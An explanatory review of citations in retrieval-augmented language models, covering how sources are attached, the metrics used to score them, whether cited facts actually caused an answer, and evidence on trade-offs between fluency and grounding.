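# Fluency and faithfulness in knowledge-grounded generation: do cited sources explain a language model's answer?

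## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in a source?

In knowledge-grounded generation, a language model writes text with documents or facts in its input, in addition to what it learned in training. Search chatbots are the most familiar example. A person types a question, the software fetches web pages, and the model writes a few fluent paragraphs with links to those pages. Bing Chat and perplexity.ai already worked this way in early 2023.

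Readers tend to take a link at the end of a sentence to mean both that the page supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the page. The two mostly go together when the author is an honest person, but a language model can cite a page that supports a sentence without having drawn on that page, because it can often write the same sentence without it. Researchers who study citations in generated text have obscured this difference by using the word "faithful" for both.

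### From a question to a cited answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model computes each distribution from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its input, which contains the question, any documents and the answer so far. A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights without any documents in the input.

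Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents for a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a model with 400 million weights to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They wrote the probability of the next token as

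$$p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ a retrieved passage, $y_{1:i-1}$ the tokens written so far and $\theta$ the weights. The passage and the weights both enter at every token. What comes out is one number per candidate token, and that number doesn't separate the passage's share from the share of the weights.

Lewis and colleagues found retrieved text and parametric memory mixing within a single book title. One version of their system could reweight the documents for each token. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it gave one document the most weight at the start of *The Sun Also Rises* and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*, but after the first token of each title the weights evened out. The researchers then gave the words "The Sun" to the same kind of model without any documents, and it completed the title. So the start of the title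 seems to have come from a document and the rest from parametric memory. Memory could also supply whole answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark, ALCE, whose prompt shows the usual way to produce a cited answer. In one example, the question is "When did US break away from England?" The software searches Wikipedia, cut into 100-word passages, and ranks the passages by how well they match the question. It then assembles a single input: an instruction to write an accurate, engaging and concise answer with citations; two worked examples; the top few passages, each with a number and a title; and the question. From this input, the model writes a sentence about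 the first step towards independence, citing two passages by number, and then a sentence about the Treaty of Paris, citing a third.

The model generates citation numbers as tokens, from the same kind of distribution as the words around them. Nothing in the procedure records which passage the model used.

### Three ways to attach a citation

Many systems don't cite sources while they generate an answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe the main ways systems produce citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*.

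The simplest way to attach a source to an answer is to answer first and look for sources later. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) gives an early description of this method. The model answers without retrieval. The software then joins the question and the answer into a search query and keeps the highest-scoring retrieved passage that contains the answer. A passage with a different answer is never chosen, however good it is.

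Another arrangement is to retrieve documents, have the model answer without citing them, and then search again for support. The retrieved documents may well have shaped the answer, but the second search runs independently of the first. It can return a page that was never in the model's input, and if it returns one of the original documents, it does so because its text matches the answer.

In the remaining option, used in the ALCE prompt, the model has the retrieved passages in its input and writes the citations together with the answer.

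Wallat and colleagues call citations from a later search unfaithful to the model "by design". Such a search uses only the finished text, so it would return the same sources for the same sentence if another model or a person had written it. An experiment by Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, comes close to demonstrating this. Their after-the-fact methods added citations to ready-made claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and recovered 74% of the sources that the dataset lists as correct. No model had written these claims from sources, so the citations could not record which sources a model had used.

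Citing after writing finds good sources fairly well. On ALCE, the more advanced after-the-fact method that Saxena and colleagues tried found 75% of the reference sources, while its counterpart that cited during writing found 37%. Two annotators from a university library also checked samples of the output by hand. Averaged over methods and datasets, they found every claim properly backed in 78% of after-the-fact answers and 69% of the others. FEVER was a partial exception, because citing during writing gave far more accurate citations there (94% against 75%) but many fewer of them. The team recommends citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, which is reasonable for readers who only want to check a claim, but these scores don't show why the model made the claim.

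The objection above doesn't apply to all "post-hoc" methods. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) explains that some of them use more than the finished text. They run after the model has answered, but trace sources through its hidden states or attention patterns, the intermediate numbers of the computation. These methods may still interpret those numbers incorrectly.

Retrieving sources before answering is the most common approach in research. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that, among approaches that use external evidence, 58% retrieve first and 18% search after answering. In another 20% the user supplies the evidence, and in the remaining 4% the model decides when to search as it writes. It can be hard to know which approach a commercial product uses. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), who included Gemini in a human evaluation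 in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, noted Google's statement that the sources Gemini cites are not necessarily the ones it used.

When a model cites sources while writing an answer, it may have used them to produce that answer, but the citations don't guarantee this. Stating what such a guarantee would mean requires careful definitions.

### When a source supports a sentence

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined support with a test that people can apply. A source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would agree with the statement "According to P, s".

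Their running example is a chatbot's reply about George Harrison, "he was 25 years old". An annotator can't check this reply on its own because it doesn't say who was 25 or when. The annotator first has to restore the full proposition, that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out, so the reply counts as supported. Other cases are less clear. A source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader already knows that those films make up the trilogy.

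The test deliberately leaves aside whether the source is right. A sentence that repeats a source's mistake passes it.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The model takes all the passages cited for a sentence, joined end to end, and outputs 1 if the sentence follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. It agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence was fully supported, and 77.6% of the time on whether an individual citation was good. That level of agreement is decent for averages over thousands of sentences, but much less reassuring for any single sentence.

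The two standard scores are computed from such verdicts, whether human or automatic. Citation precision is the share of citations that support something in the sentence they are attached to. Citation coverage, which many papers call citation recall, is the share of sentences needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Both definitions follow the 2024 paper by Worledge and colleagues. An invented answer about cycling shows how the scores work. Its first sentence adapts an example from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023).

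| Sentence | Its citations | Citations that support it | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. | A page on cycling and the heart; a page on cycling and cholesterol | 2 of 2 | Yes, from both pages together |
| 2. It strengthens the leg muscles. | A page on cycling and leg muscles; a page on bicycle locks | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| 3. It improves sleep and mood. | A page on mattress prices | 0 of 1 | No |
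| 4. It puts less strain on the knees than running. | None | None | No |

Three of the five citations support something in their sentence, so precision is 3/5. Two of the four sentences that need a source have full support, so coverage is 2/4. The scores reflect different faults. Removing the citation to the page on bicycle locks would raise precision to 3/4 and leave coverage unchanged. Sentence 4 lowers coverage but doesn't affect precision, because it has no citation.

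Every common way of counting gives the same result in this example, but small changes can make the results differ. Suppose the page cited for sentence 3 had confirmed the effect on sleep but not mentioned mood. Under the definition above, precision rises to 4/5. Under the rules of Liu and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, it stays at 3/5, because they count partial support only when the citations together support the whole sentence. Gao's rule also marks a citation as irrelevant if it supports only part of a sentence and another citation already supports all of it. *ALiiCE* (2024) objects that such a citation can be reasonable. Precision figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the scores have the same name.

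Both scores would be the same if the model had written all four sentences from memory and the software had found the pages afterwards.

### When a source produced a sentence

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, called the two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. A corroborative attribution is a source whose content supports the text, whether by an exact match, a paraphrase or entailment. The same text from another model would have the same corroborating sources. A contributive attribution is a source that influenced a particular model's production of the text.

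They test whether a source mattered by comparing the model with the same model trained without that source. In their example, the original model gives the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the retrained model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original figure no longer follows from the answer, so the source counts as contributive. If it answers 3,475,000 metres, the content is unchanged and the source doesn't count. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. Methods for tracing the effect of training data sometimes flag texts unrelated to the content of the output.

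Worledge and colleagues define contribution only for training data. The same comparison makes sense in RAG, where the sources are in the input, and it takes far less compute there because anyone who runs the model can remove a document from the input without retraining.

For RAG, the definition that later work has taken up is that of Wallat and colleagues. Let $A$ be the set of documents that the system retrieved as context, $s$ a statement in the answer and $c$ the claim behind it. A citation of document $a_j$ for $s$ is faithful if

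- $a_j$ belongs to $A$,
- $a_j$ supports $c$, and
- $a_j$ had a causal impact on $c$.

Separating the statement from the claim matters because the model in the study often attached citations to very short spans. In one example, the cited span is only the word "tallest", but the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A faithful citation must support the claim, but support alone isn't enough. An answer written from memory, with sources added later, does not meet the first condition because the model had no documents in its context.

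Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. If it took the answer from document 1, the citation is faithful. But it may have produced the answer from parametric memory, without relying on the document, and then cited document 1 because it seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer, citation and document are the same in both cases, so a reader who follows the link will find support for the answer either way, and an NLI checker will classify it as supported.

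A citation of document 2 would be easier to catch, since that document contains the word "Berlin" but not the claim. The opposite mismatch can also occur, where the model draws on and cites a document that doesn't contain the statement.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that a check for support can't detect a post-rationalized citation, because the cited source does support the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further and concludes that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is post-rationalized, so researchers have to look inside the model. The Berlin example doesn't quite establish that, because it shows only that we can't tell from a single answer where it came from. Researchers can also change the documents, run the model again and compare the two answers, and *Cited but Unused* bases its whole method on such comparisons.

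Wallat and colleagues suggest two such comparisons as conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement or the process that produced it should change. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should not change unless the answer does. Their experiments test only the second condition, and the wording of the first suggests why. Suppose someone changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in document 1 and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may never have used the document, or it may have used it the first time and fallen back on memory once the document looked wrong. The definition allows for both possibilities, but the output is the same in either case, so it doesn't show whether the process changed.

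Much of the literature still uses "faithful" to mean only that a source supports a claim. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), for example, "claim-citation faithfulness" means that the citation backs the claim. The paper measures this with a text-similarity score, ratings from GPT-5.4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and human evaluation. A high score is evidence that the source supports the claim, but not that the source caused the model to make it. Calling such a claim "supported" and keeping "faithful citation" for the definition with the causal condition avoids confusing the two.

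### Plausible and faithful explanations

The causal sense of the word is older than chatbots that cite sources. It comes from research on explaining what models do, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticized a similar confusion between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper describes systems in which a separate component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's decision. These justifications tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the decision. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

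Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can't measure faithfulness. People who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation, so they are rating how convincing it looks. Better performance by the people who use an explanation doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Citations can also help readers without being faithful. A reader who checks a source carefully learns more about whether the claim is true, but nothing about whether the model drew the claim from that source.

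Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, and they argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. This is awkward for the definition of a faithful citation, which requires causal impact but sets no minimum. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 with no documents and 0.99 with document 1 in its input. The document had an effect, but few people would say that the answer came from it. A working test needs a threshold for how much effect is enough, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

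## Why were selected facts expected to explain a model's output?

The hope that a visible source would explain a text predates chatbots with links. Around 2020, several research groups built systems that first choose a few sentences or documents and then use them to answer. People can inspect only the answer when a model relies on parametric memory, but a system that picks sentences from Wikipedia also provides a list of what it picked. A number of papers treated that list as an explanation, or at least part of one.

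### What the early papers promised

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker, the "wizard", could read Wikipedia passages that a search had found based on the conversation so far. Before replying, the wizard clicked on the sentence that the reply would draw on, out of about 61 candidates, or on an option for using none. A model trained on these conversations learns to choose a sentence, which researchers call knowledge selection, and to write the reply. Dinan and colleagues promise dialogue "with clear grounding", but they don't claim that showing the chosen sentence makes a model transparent. The grounding comes from the human wizards, who picked a sentence and then wrote from it.

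*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) made a stronger claim. It introduced a dataset of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the earlier band of a musician in the group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. According to one article, the group's frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the album was due. According to another, he had been the lead singer of Malfunkshun. The workers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences they had used to answer them, which the dataset calls supporting facts. They marked five for this question.

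A system has to output the supporting facts along with the answer. Yang and colleagues wrote that the facts allow systems to "explain the predictions", and that comparing a system's facts with the workers' facts would "test the explainability of a model". This comparison measures agreement with a person, so a system that listed the same five sentences would get a perfect score even if it had reached the answer "Malfunkshun" in some other way.

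Retrieval researchers made a similar promise. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a document retriever together with a model that fills in missing words. They pointed out that it is hard to tell what a network's weights store and where, whereas their method "explicitly exposes the role of world knowledge" because the model has to decide what to retrieve. They added that users would need to know where an answer came from to trust it. A few months later, Lewis and colleagues wrote in the RAG paper that "accessed knowledge can be inspected and interpreted". Elsewhere they more cautiously credited the readable index with "a form of interpretability".

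*A Survey of Knowledge-Enhanced Text Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) covered more than 80 papers and repeated REALM's phrase about the role of world knowledge word for word. Some systems search a knowledge graph, a network in which relations such as "is the capital of" link entities such as Tokyo and Japan, and write from the path they find. The survey's boldest claim is that this gives "better interpretability for the entire generation process".

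Such language is still common. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) describes HotpotQA as a task in which systems predict supporting facts "to explain the reasoning". *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) presents retrieval as a remedy for models whose knowledge is stored in their weights, where its provenance is "difficult to trace".

### From a readable fact to an explained sentence

None of these papers sets out the reasoning in full, but the claims seem to rest on four steps:

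1. The system chooses particular facts from a store that people can read.
2. It produces its output with those facts in the input.
3. The output therefore comes from those facts.
4. Anyone who sees the facts therefore sees why the model wrote what it did.

Steps 1 and 2 only describe the systems, which are useful because anyone can read, correct or update the store. Step 3 is less certain because it requires the facts to have determined the output, and a fact can be in the input without doing so.

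The best early evidence for step 3 comes from Lewis and colleagues, who swapped their system's index. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each post. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one mismatched pair and 4% for the other. A model that answered only from memory would have given the same names with either index, so the documents clearly affected the answers. But the swap replaced all the passages at once, so it doesn't show which passage produced which answer, and the same system could also finish Hemingway's titles from memory.

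Guu and colleagues found that a model can learn to ignore its documents, because an untrained retriever returns unrelated ones early in training. The retriever then gets no useful signal about which documents help, so it can't improve. The researchers avoided this by first training the retriever on an easier task, matching a sentence to the document it came from. They also added an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, for missing words that the model can fill in without looking anything up.

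REALM's mathematics allows a closer look at a single prediction. The probability of an output $y$ for an input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's probability for document $z$, and $p(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability of the output when the model reads that document. In one example, the model has to fill in "Fermat" in a sentence about why an equilateral triangle is easy to draw with a straightedge and compass, the reason being that 3 is a Fermat prime. With a document about the Fermat prime 257, it gives the word a probability of 1.0. Averaged over the top eight retrieved documents, the probability is 0.129. So this document made a large difference, but only the comparison of probabilities reveals that. A bare list of eight documents could look just the same beside a word that the model had filled in from grammar alone.

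Step 4 asks for still more, since a reader would also have to see why the system chose the fact and how it got from the fact to the output. REALM's training rule gives a general answer to the question of choice. At each training step, the retriever's score for a document moves in proportion to

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

which is positive when the correct output is more probable with that document than on average. The retriever therefore learns to prefer documents that help the prediction. For any particular document, though, the reason for the choice is a product of two long lists of numbers, one computed from the question and one from the document. People can read the document but not the numbers.

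In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the best selection model picked the same sentence as the human wizard in 25.5% of turns on familiar topics, compared with 2.7% for random choice. Because a conversational reply can start from many different sentences, a different pick isn't necessarily a mistake, but a reader who sees the chosen sentence can't easily guess why the system chose it over the other sixty.

A list of facts also does not show how the model got from them to its answer. The five sentences about Andrew Wood let a reader work out that he is the musician in question and that Malfunkshun was his earlier band. But the list would be the same if the model had simply picked a band name from the paragraph that also mentions Mother Love Bone.

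A path through a knowledge graph comes closer to showing a derivation because its steps at least have an order. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of paths may not capture the full context of the reasoning. They also found that, for three text-generation datasets, the part of a common-sense graph within two links of the input contained only 11.4%, 8.1% and 5.7% of the concepts in the output texts. Any model that writes such texts has to get most of its content from somewhere else.

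### When the writer sees only the selected fact

The argument is much stronger for systems in which the component that writes the reply receives only what another component has selected. Dinan and colleagues' "two-stage" model works this way. One network selects a single sentence. A second network, trained separately, receives the conversation and that sentence, encodes them afresh and writes the reply. The second network never receives the other candidate sentences, so they can influence the reply only by affecting which sentence is selected. Some later systems that select quotations before writing rely on the same idea.

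This establishes which document could have influenced the reply, which ordinary RAG with ten passages in the input does not. But the writer can also draw on information stored in its weights. Dinan and colleagues trained it to produce replies without the selected sentence by hiding that sentence in a fraction of the training examples. They used this technique, which they call knowledge dropout, to keep replies sensible when the selector picked a poor sentence. On familiar topics, it reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the human reply, so lower is better) from 54.8 to 46.5. However, a writer trained this way may also reply without using the sentence when the sentence is good. The model usually copied large fragments of the Wikipedia text, but its replies sometimes contained a wrong date, name or word.

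The bottleneck also doesn't explain why a sentence was selected, and the reply depends heavily on that selection. Dinan and colleagues measured how closely the words of a reply matched those of the human wizard, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model without any Wikipedia text scored 17.8. The two-stage model scored 18.9 when it chose its own sentence and 30.6 when given the wizard's sentence. Some gain was expected because the wizard's reply drew on that sentence, but the writer clearly uses the sentence it is given. In one conversation about dairy farming, the model's reply abruptly stated that the iPhone was first released in 2007. If the selector had supplied a sentence about the iPhone, displaying it would show where the remark came from, but not why the selector chose it.

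### Early tests on multi-step questions

Most early HotpotQA systems used a shared network to encode the question and the paragraphs, and two separate components to predict the answer and the supporting facts. They had no bottleneck restricting the answer component to the selected facts. Training rewarded each prediction for being correct but did not require the two to be related.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined the outputs of two such systems and found that the listed facts often didn't support the answers. Some answers didn't appear in any of the listed facts, so the system must have used a sentence it didn't show. Some listed facts were unrelated to the answer, and a few didn't mention the people or things in the question.

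To measure the problem, they removed up to four of the selected facts from the input, starting with the one that the system rated most relevant, and counted how many answers changed. They then did the same with unselected facts. If the selected facts explained the answers perfectly, removing them would always change the answer (unless another sentence repeated the information), and removing other facts never would. The researchers combined the two rates, $c_{\text{rel}}$ for selected facts and $c_{\text{irr}}$ for unselected ones, into a fact-removal score:

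$$\text{FARM} = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}}$$

They tested two changes of their own against an existing system. The first, "Select & Forget", blanks out the encodings of all unselected facts before the system predicts an answer. The second, a coupling penalty, raises the training loss unless the system gets both the answer and the facts right.

| | Existing system | Coupling penalty | Select & Forget | Both changes |
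|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed after removing selected facts | 77.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Answers that changed after removing unselected facts | 16.4% | 11.4% | 13.9% | 10.4% |
| Answers located outside the selected facts | 11.6% | 6.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Fact-removal score | 66.2% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 60.0 | 60.6 |

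In the existing system, nearly a quarter of the answers stayed the same when the facts that were supposed to explain them were removed. Repeated information in the ten paragraphs may account for some of these cases. The coupling penalty improved the scores partly by making the system list more sentences. The longer lists included more of the human-marked facts, but a larger share of the listed sentences were wrong.

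The result for Select & Forget is more surprising. Its answer component receives only the selected facts, yet removing other facts still changed 13.9% of its answers. This could happen in two ways. The network reads all the paragraphs together before it blanks anything out, so the encoding of a selected sentence can include information from neighbouring sentences. Removing sentences can also change which facts the system selects. Encoding the selected sentence afresh, as Dinan and colleagues did, prevents only the first.

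Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tested whether systems combine facts to reach their answers. Their example asks for a country that became independent when the Cold War started. To reason soundly, a model would take the year, 1947, from a sentence about the Cold War and use it to find the sentence about India. But if only one sentence in the input mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time, a model can answer "India" from that sentence alone. It can find the Cold War sentence separately, by its topic, and list both sentences as supporting facts. The answer and supporting facts are then correct, even though the model never connected the two facts.

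For each HotpotQA question, the researchers made two copies of the input, each missing one of the two supporting paragraphs, and ran the model on each copy. They kept whichever answer the model scored higher and merged the two lists of facts. Anything the model gets right this way does not require seeing both paragraphs at once.

XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 out of 100 for its answers on the full input, but by the test's measure only 17.5 of those points came from connecting the facts. A much simpler, older network got about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent progress in multi-step reasoning came from something else. The same shortcut worked for choosing the supporting facts. After training on the split inputs, XLNet scored 91.2 for identifying the right paragraphs and 75.7 for the right sentences. A model can therefore do well on HotpotQA's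 own test of explainability without relating one fact to another.

The figure of 17.5 is an estimate, since a model may behave differently when half the evidence is missing. But the results barely changed when the researchers first trained the models on a small share of the split inputs. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that their test is unfair to a model that already has one of the facts in memory and connects it properly to the other. This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model is transparent. The model could take the year the Cold War began from memory and still list the Cold War sentence as a supporting fact.

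The systems in both of these earlier experiments picked short answers out of supplied paragraphs, whereas current models can write out an explanation in full sentences. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested such explanations by giving models questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another multi-step dataset, together with the correct answers, and asking them to explain why the answers were correct. The explanations frequently failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. They left out key facts, followed faulty chains of reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA but less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

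The researchers supplied the answer, so an explanation of this kind can't record how the model found it. The study tests whether the explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful, but it still weakens step 4, because a model can have the right answer and facts and explain poorly how they connect.

### Using facts to check an answer

Defenders of supporting facts can reply that a fact can help people check an answer even if it explains nothing about the model. Someone who reads the sentences about Andrew Wood can confirm that Malfunkshun is the correct answer, however the model arrived at it. This is a good reply only if people read the sentences.

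Schuff and colleagues tested the idea with 40 people. Each person judged whether the answers to 25 questions were correct, using answers and facts from one of four sources: the existing system, the coupling penalty, Select & Forget or the human annotations. Compared with the existing system, the share of correct judgements was 10.8% higher with the coupling penalty and 9.2% higher with Select & Forget. People also accepted fewer wrong answers, by 6.4% and 9.3% respectively. The standard HotpotQA scores predicted these benefits poorly. The fact-removal score ranked the systems in the same order as people's success at avoiding wrong answers, but with so few systems, that could easily be chance.

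These results suggest that usefulness for checking is partly related to the link between fact and answer, since the systems with the closer link helped people more. This makes sense for wrong answers, because a reader who sees the sentence a system misread has a chance to notice the mistake. HotpotQA's scoring gives no credit for this, because it compares the facts only with those that support the correct answer. But the study can't show that the closer link caused the improvement, because the systems also differed in which questions they answered correctly.

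Some decisions depend on what produced an answer. Suppose a hospital discovers that a guideline in its document collection is wrong and wants to find the past answers that relied on it. Searching for answers that list the guideline as a supporting fact would return some that the model would have given without it, and miss others that relied on it without listing it.

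## Does fluent writing cost grounding?

A model that copies its source word for word can hardly depart from it, but copied sentences may read badly together or fail to answer the question. Rewording them can fix both problems, but each change can introduce an error. Many researchers have therefore expected a trade-off between fluency and grounding, which in their experiments usually means how well the sources support the text.

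### Why a trade-off could arise

Training teaches a language model to predict the words that people write. A document in the input makes its wording more probable, but common phrases remain probable too. If a source says that a drug "may reduce" pain, the model may still write that it "reduces" pain because people write that more often. Grounding also rules out many fluent sentences, so the most natural reply is sometimes one that the source doesn't support.

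The way the software picks tokens adds a further risk. It can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature $T$, the probability $p_i$ of a token becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged, and as $T$ approaches 0 nearly all the probability moves to the top token. Suppose the source gives the year as 1968, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1968 and 0.1 to 1969. At $T = 1$ it writes the wrong year one time in ten, but at $T = 0.5$ only about once in eighty. A long answer contains many such choices. If ten tokens each have a 2% chance of going wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one error. The model then generates the rest of the answer with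 the wrong token in its input.

Models also learn from human writing that its sources don't fully support. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked two linguists to compare 200 human-written replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia* with the source sentences the writers had chosen. The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the replies. Crowd workers who checked 4,000 replies found it in 74.4%, and the figure was also above 60% in two similar datasets.

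Dziri and colleagues call all such unsourced material hallucination, even if it is true. About half of the unsourced material in the wizards' replies was opinion, feeling or personal experience, which is normal in conversation. Some of the added facts may have come from other Wikipedia passages on the wizard's screen. Still, a model trained to imitate these replies learns to add unsourced material as part of writing naturally.

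The linguists then judged replies from three models trained on the same conversations. The third, CTRL, is a version of GPT-2 with extra input tokens that steer it towards the evidence. The table leaves out vague replies such as "Sounds good".

| Writer | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported, but a poor fit for the conversation | Supported and fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
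| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-2 and DoHA added even more unsupported content than the people who wrote their training replies. Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons, including random sampling and relying too heavily on the words already written, but they didn't test them separately. CTRL sharply reduced unsupported replies, mostly by copying large pieces of the evidence whether or not they fitted the conversation. Its share of replies that were both supported and fitting was higher than GPT-2's but below the human share.

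Careful rewriting can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one sentence of a search engine's answer says the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet and also imaged the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region. The NASA page cited for the exoplanet claim reports only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The search engine changed the confirmation into an image, then combined this mistake with a claim that another page does support. Leaving words out can also mislead readers, for instance if a summary of medical advice omits the age group it applies to.

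### Model size and a fixed budget of context

In 2023, researchers looked for a trade-off between fluency and grounding in PaLM, a Google language model, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They took 100 dialogues from QReCC, a dataset of conversational questions, each paired with its correct answer and the web page the answer came from. The models wrote the next reply at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The inputs varied in whether they included the correct page, the earlier conversation or an instruction to use the evidence.

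For grounding, an NLI checker compared each reply with the page two sentences at a time and kept the highest score. Its verdicts matched those of human raters 87% of the time, against 75% when it read the whole page at once. For fluency, the researchers used "sensibleness", which is whether a reply makes sense in the conversation. PaLM itself gave these ratings after seeing examples of human ones. The researchers combined the two scores, $a$ for attribution and $s$ for sensibleness, into

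$$F_1 = \frac{2as}{a + s}$$

which is high only if both are high.

They distinguished two kinds of trade-off. A "global" comparison is between different models and inputs, where one setup can beat another on both fluency and grounding. A "local" trade-off holds the model, the task and some limited resource fixed, so gaining on one measure means losing on the other.

Having the right page and the conversation in the input mattered most. With both present, $F_1$ rose with model size and fell with temperature. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 helped about as much as moving up to the next model size. It isn't surprising that larger models could improve on both measures, since following a conversation and following a source both depend on using the input well.

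To study the local trade-off, the researchers gave the 540-billion-parameter model a fixed amount of context. They began with the whole conversation and no evidence, then replaced the oldest turns one by one with sentences from the page, until the model had the whole page and none of the conversation, including the user's question. As the evidence replaced the conversation, replies became better supported but less sensible, while $F_1$ stayed roughly the same.

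A larger model can't avoid this, because it can't recover a question that isn't in the input. But the result is about room in the input and is little evidence about style. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* when they hid random words from T5, a much smaller model. Hiding parts of the conversation raised T5's score for attribution to the evidence and lowered its score for fitting the conversation. Hiding parts of the evidence did the opposite.

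Another of the PaLM experiments comes closer to showing a conflict between making sense and staying supported by the source. The researchers used seven prompts to get seven replies to each dialogue, then chose one reply by its automatic scores. Choosing the reply with the highest attribution score gave better support. Discarding replies that didn't make sense before choosing by attribution gave more sensible replies with somewhat less support, so the best-supported reply did not always make sense. Both methods beat the individual prompts on $F_1$, and choosing among replies this way let the smallest model do about as well as the largest did without it. However, the researchers used the same scores to choose and grade the replies, which probably exaggerates the gain.

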